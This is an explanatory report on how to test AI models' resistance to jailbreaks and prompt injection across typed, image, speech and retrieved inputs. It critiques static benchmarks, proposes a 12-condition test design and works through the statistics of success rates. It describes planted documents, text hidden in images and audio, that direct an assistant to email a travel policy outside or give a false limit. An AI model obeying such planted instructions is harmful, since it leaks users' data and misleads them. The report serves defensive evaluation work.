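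Cisco's commercial interest is one reason for caution. Conley and Chang also took the success labels from an existing dataset without rechecking them, and their team had chosen the prompts partly for their high success rates. The figures therefore do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The models were also tested without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have, and none of the 15 models is among the four compared in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

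Conley and Chang recommend holding back a release if the success rate for any of the three worst types of single-turn attack rises by more than three points. They chose that threshold because sampling error for a whole model was at most 2.11 points. But that margin is for all 2,006 prompts, and each type of attack has only a fraction of them. With 100 prompts and a success rate of 37.5%, the margin is about 9.5 points, so many rises of more than three points would be due to chance.

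### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In a conversation, an attacker can respond to a refusal. Attackers can also adapt to the defence as a whole by finding out what a filter blocks and searching for something it misses. A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks can't adapt in either way, so it measures resistance only to the attacks on the list, and developers have had time to prepare for any that are already public.

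*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) argues that such tests overstate the strength of defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Boundary Point Jailbreaking and the version of Best-of-N that Hughes and colleagues adapted to Cygnet support this view, since both got past defences that had held against standard attacks.

Conley and Chang cite a related meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues that compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability. Scores on static robustness tests correlated closely with models' general capabilities, while scores on dynamic tests correlated much less. An improvement on a fixed list of attacks may therefore partly reflect a more capable model rather than better safeguards.

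MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, and for version 1.0 it intends to hide the harmful requests too. Secrecy stops developers from training on the test, but it doesn't make the attacks adapt. Outsiders also can't check whether the selection of tactics is fair, because Goel and colleagues won't name even the papers they took them from. Maple and colleagues want auditors to be able to make this kind of check. A possible compromise is to publish the categories and the number of attacks in each, and let a few independent reviewers see the attacks themselves.

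In an adaptive test, the tester has to fix the attackers' resources instead of the attacks. The report should state how many queries the attackers could make, how much time and money they had, what they knew about the defence, and whether they could see when a filter had blocked them. The result still depends on the attackers' skill, so it is harder to reproduce than a score on a fixed list. An adaptive test is better than a fixed list for deciding whether a defence is strong enough to rely on, but worse for checking whether a new version of a product has deteriorated.

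### A design for all three surfaces

The experiments on text, images, speech and retrieval suggest that a test covering all of them should put the same harmful requests through every surface and change one thing at a time. The next table lists 12 conditions and the baseline condition for each.

| | What the model receives | Baseline | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typed request | None | Starting point |
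| 2 | Typed request with a blank image | 1 | Effect of having any image |
| 3 | Request written in an image | 2 | Effect of reading the words from a picture |
| 4 | Disguised request, typed, with a blank image | 2 | Effect of the disguise |
| 5 | The same disguise in a picture | 4 | Effect of picturing the disguise |
| 6 | Spoken request | 1 | Effect of sound |
| 7 | Typed request with random documents | 1 | Effect of adding documents |
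| 8 | Typed request with on-topic documents | 7 | Effect of the subject |
| 9 | Typed request with documents containing the answer | 8 | Effect of harmful information |
| 10 | Harmless question with a planted text document | The question with a clean document | Effect of the planted text |
| 11 | The same planted content as an image inside a file | 10 | Effect of hiding it in an image |
| 12 | The same planted content as speech in a recording | 10 | Effect of hiding it in sound |

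Conditions 1 and 7 to 9 use the four document conditions of *RAG-Safety-Bench*. The documents should have similar lengths, and condition 1 should use the same instruction as the others wherever possible. Otherwise, a change in length or instructions could cause an effect that appears to come from the documents. For a product that accepts no images, condition 4 would omit the blank image.

In the last three conditions, the user asks a harmless question, such as the hotel limit for Lyon, and the attacker's content stays the same. For instance, an instruction to send the travel policy to an outside address might appear in a file first as text, then in a diagram, then in a recorded meeting. The test should also include a planted false statement, such as a limit of €400, because a defence against injected instructions may not stop it. Software can often check whether these attacks worked without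 a judge model, by recording whether the assistant tried to send the policy or gave the false figure.

The tester should at first insert the documents directly, as *RAG-Safety-Bench* does. For a finished product, the tester then has to run the whole system, because a planted document has to meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition:

*P*(success) = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(success if retrieved)

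If the retriever picks a planted file half the time and the model then follows it 90% of the time, the attack succeeds 45% of the time. An operator who knows both rates can tell whether to work on the corpus or on the model.

A test must allow the same number of attempts on every surface, because Best-of-N showed that more attempts can raise a success rate severalfold. A practical choice is to report the share of requests that succeed on the first attempt, which suits attacks through planted documents, and the share that succeed within ten attempts, which suits attacks by users.

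At least three judges from different developers should label the answers, since safety classifiers often disagree. People should check a sample from each condition, including answers to attacked prompts, where the AILuminate judge made many of its mistakes. The labels should separate refusals from misunderstandings, or a model that can't read a picture will seem to have refused the request.

Each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart. Scale AI's *Fortress* does this for text. It pairs each of its more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts with a benign one, and scores every model separately on risky answers and needless refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. A test of all three surfaces should put the harmless counterparts through the same conditions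 as the harmful requests, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's reaction to a white rectangle shows.

Using the same requests on every surface also makes small differences easier to detect, because the tester can look only at requests whose outcome changed. Suppose 15 of 300 requests succeed only as pictures and three only as text. If the form made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If each surface were tested with different requests, the same totals could arise because one surface had easier requests.

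### How a low average can hide a weak surface

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests an assistant on 3,000 attacks, most of them typed because typed attacks are the easiest to produce.

| Surface | Attacks | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Image from the user | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Speech | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Retrieved text | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Image inside a retrieved file | 50 | 20 | 40% |
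| All surfaces | 3,000 | 59 | 2% |

The overall rate of 2% applies to an attacker who picks surfaces in the same proportions as the developer did. But an attacker who discovers the last surface will use only that one and succeed about 40% of the time.

Weighting the surfaces equally raises the average to 9.4%, which is still far below that attacker's success rate. The average would also be a poor guide to progress. If the developer stopped all 20 successful typed attacks, the overall rate would fall by a third, to 1.3%, but the attacker who puts images in files would succeed as often as before. If the developer instead stopped every attack that uses images in files, the overall rate would also fall to 1.3%, even though the two repairs have very different value.

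A report should therefore give the rate for each surface and highlight the highest, with a margin of error, because a surface with few tests can have the highest rate by chance. Here, 20 successes in 50 attacks put the true rate between roughly 26% and 54%, so the weakness is real even though the sample is small.

### What zero successes in 300 can show

Small samples are less useful for showing that a surface is strong. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

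(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. A tester who sees no successes in 300 trials can therefore rule out a rate much above 1%, but not 1% itself. At that rate, an assistant that received 10,000 such attacks would give way about 100 times.

Spreading the 300 trials over six surfaces leaves only 50 for each, and if none of the 50 succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Conley and Chang had only five multi-turn attacks for most combinations of model and subject. If none of the five succeeded, the true rate could be as high as 45%. They rightly advise against drawing conclusions about single models from such small groups.

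Independent trials are also hard to achieve. Thirty requests in ten wordings each make 300 trials, but if the model's response depends almost entirely on the request, the test is effectively a sample of 30. The upper limit is then about 9.5%.

### The cost of covering every surface

If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests in conditions 1 to 9, the test needs 27,000 responses. The three planted conditions, with 300 items and ten attempts at each, add 9,000. One attempt at each of 300 harmless counterparts in the first nine conditions adds 2,700. The total is 38,700 responses and, with three judges labelling each one, 116,100 labels. Conversations, adaptive attacks and clean documents for the last three conditions would add more.

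The number of tests grows quickly when surfaces are combined. Three forms of request (text, image and speech) and four document conditions already make 12 combinations, before adding any disguise or second language. Combinations still need testing because weaknesses can reinforce each other, as they did when Derner and Batistič put Valencian requests into images.

A company can avoid much of this testing by covering only the surfaces its product exposes. An assistant that takes typed questions and retrieves only plain text needs conditions 1, 4 and 7 to 10, or 19,500 responses by the same count, about half the total. A typed chat without retrieval needs only conditions 1 and 4, or 6,600 responses. The company could spend the savings on more requests or a skilled red team for those surfaces, which would probably teach it more than light testing of inputs its product can't receive.

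The developer of a general-purpose model can skip fewer tests, because it can't know which surfaces its customers will expose. It could run the full set of conditions once per major release and publish each result with the settings used. A customer would then have to test only its own system prompt, filters, retriever and tools. Conley and Chang note that Anthropic's public risk reports currently concentrate on thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and do not give this kind of detail.

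A customer also has to work out which surfaces are exposed, and the chat window doesn't reliably show them. A travel assistant with no button for uploading pictures may still receive them as scanned email attachments. The customer should start by listing everything that can reach the model and who can put it there, then review the list whenever someone connects a new source or tool.
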